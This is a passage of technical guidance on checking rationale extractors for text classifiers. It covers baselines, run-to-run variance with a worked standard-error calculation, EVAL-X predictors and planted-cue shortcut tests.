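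The hospital should decide in advance how much accuracy it can give up. On medical trial reports, keeping only a tenth of the text lowered FRESH's macro F1 by 7 points. If that loss is unacceptable, the hospital could try longer excerpts, which may reduce it. It could also use a model that reads the whole document and extract rationales post hoc, but the doctor would then no longer see everything the prediction depended on.

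### Checks before use

Any extractor should beat a random selection with the same number of words in the same form, so a method that selects unbroken passages should be compared with random passages. The comparison has to use the same task model, because retraining can make a model react more strongly to any missing word. Simple rules, such as marking the first sentence or the most frequent words, are also useful baselines. The extractor should beat the baselines on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because a good score on only one can mislead, as L2E's did.

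A learned extractor needs more than one training run, and even three may be too few. On SST, Dual LM scored 0.054 higher than 50-step IG in comprehensiveness, with standard deviations of 0.090 and 0.017 respectively. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.090² + 0.017²)/n), so the lead would exceed two standard errors only with about 12 runs of each. Heuristics that sample, such as KernelSHAP, need repeated runs on the same texts to show whether the top words stay the same.

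Another test uses a separate predictor, such as EVAL-X, trained on random subsets of words about as long as the rationales. In a pipeline, this test can reveal whether the extractor is encoding the answer in its choice of words. For a task model that reads the full text, it shows whether the selected words contain evidence for the predicted class, without relying on that model's output for fragments.

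The last check is to plant a cue in a retrained copy of the system, as in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests, and see whether the extractor ranks it at the top. This test is hard for an extractor trained on gold rationales, because no annotator marked the cue. A Dual LM extractor would probably miss it. The moderators could still use its highlights to find the relevant passage, but the auditor would need a different extractor.
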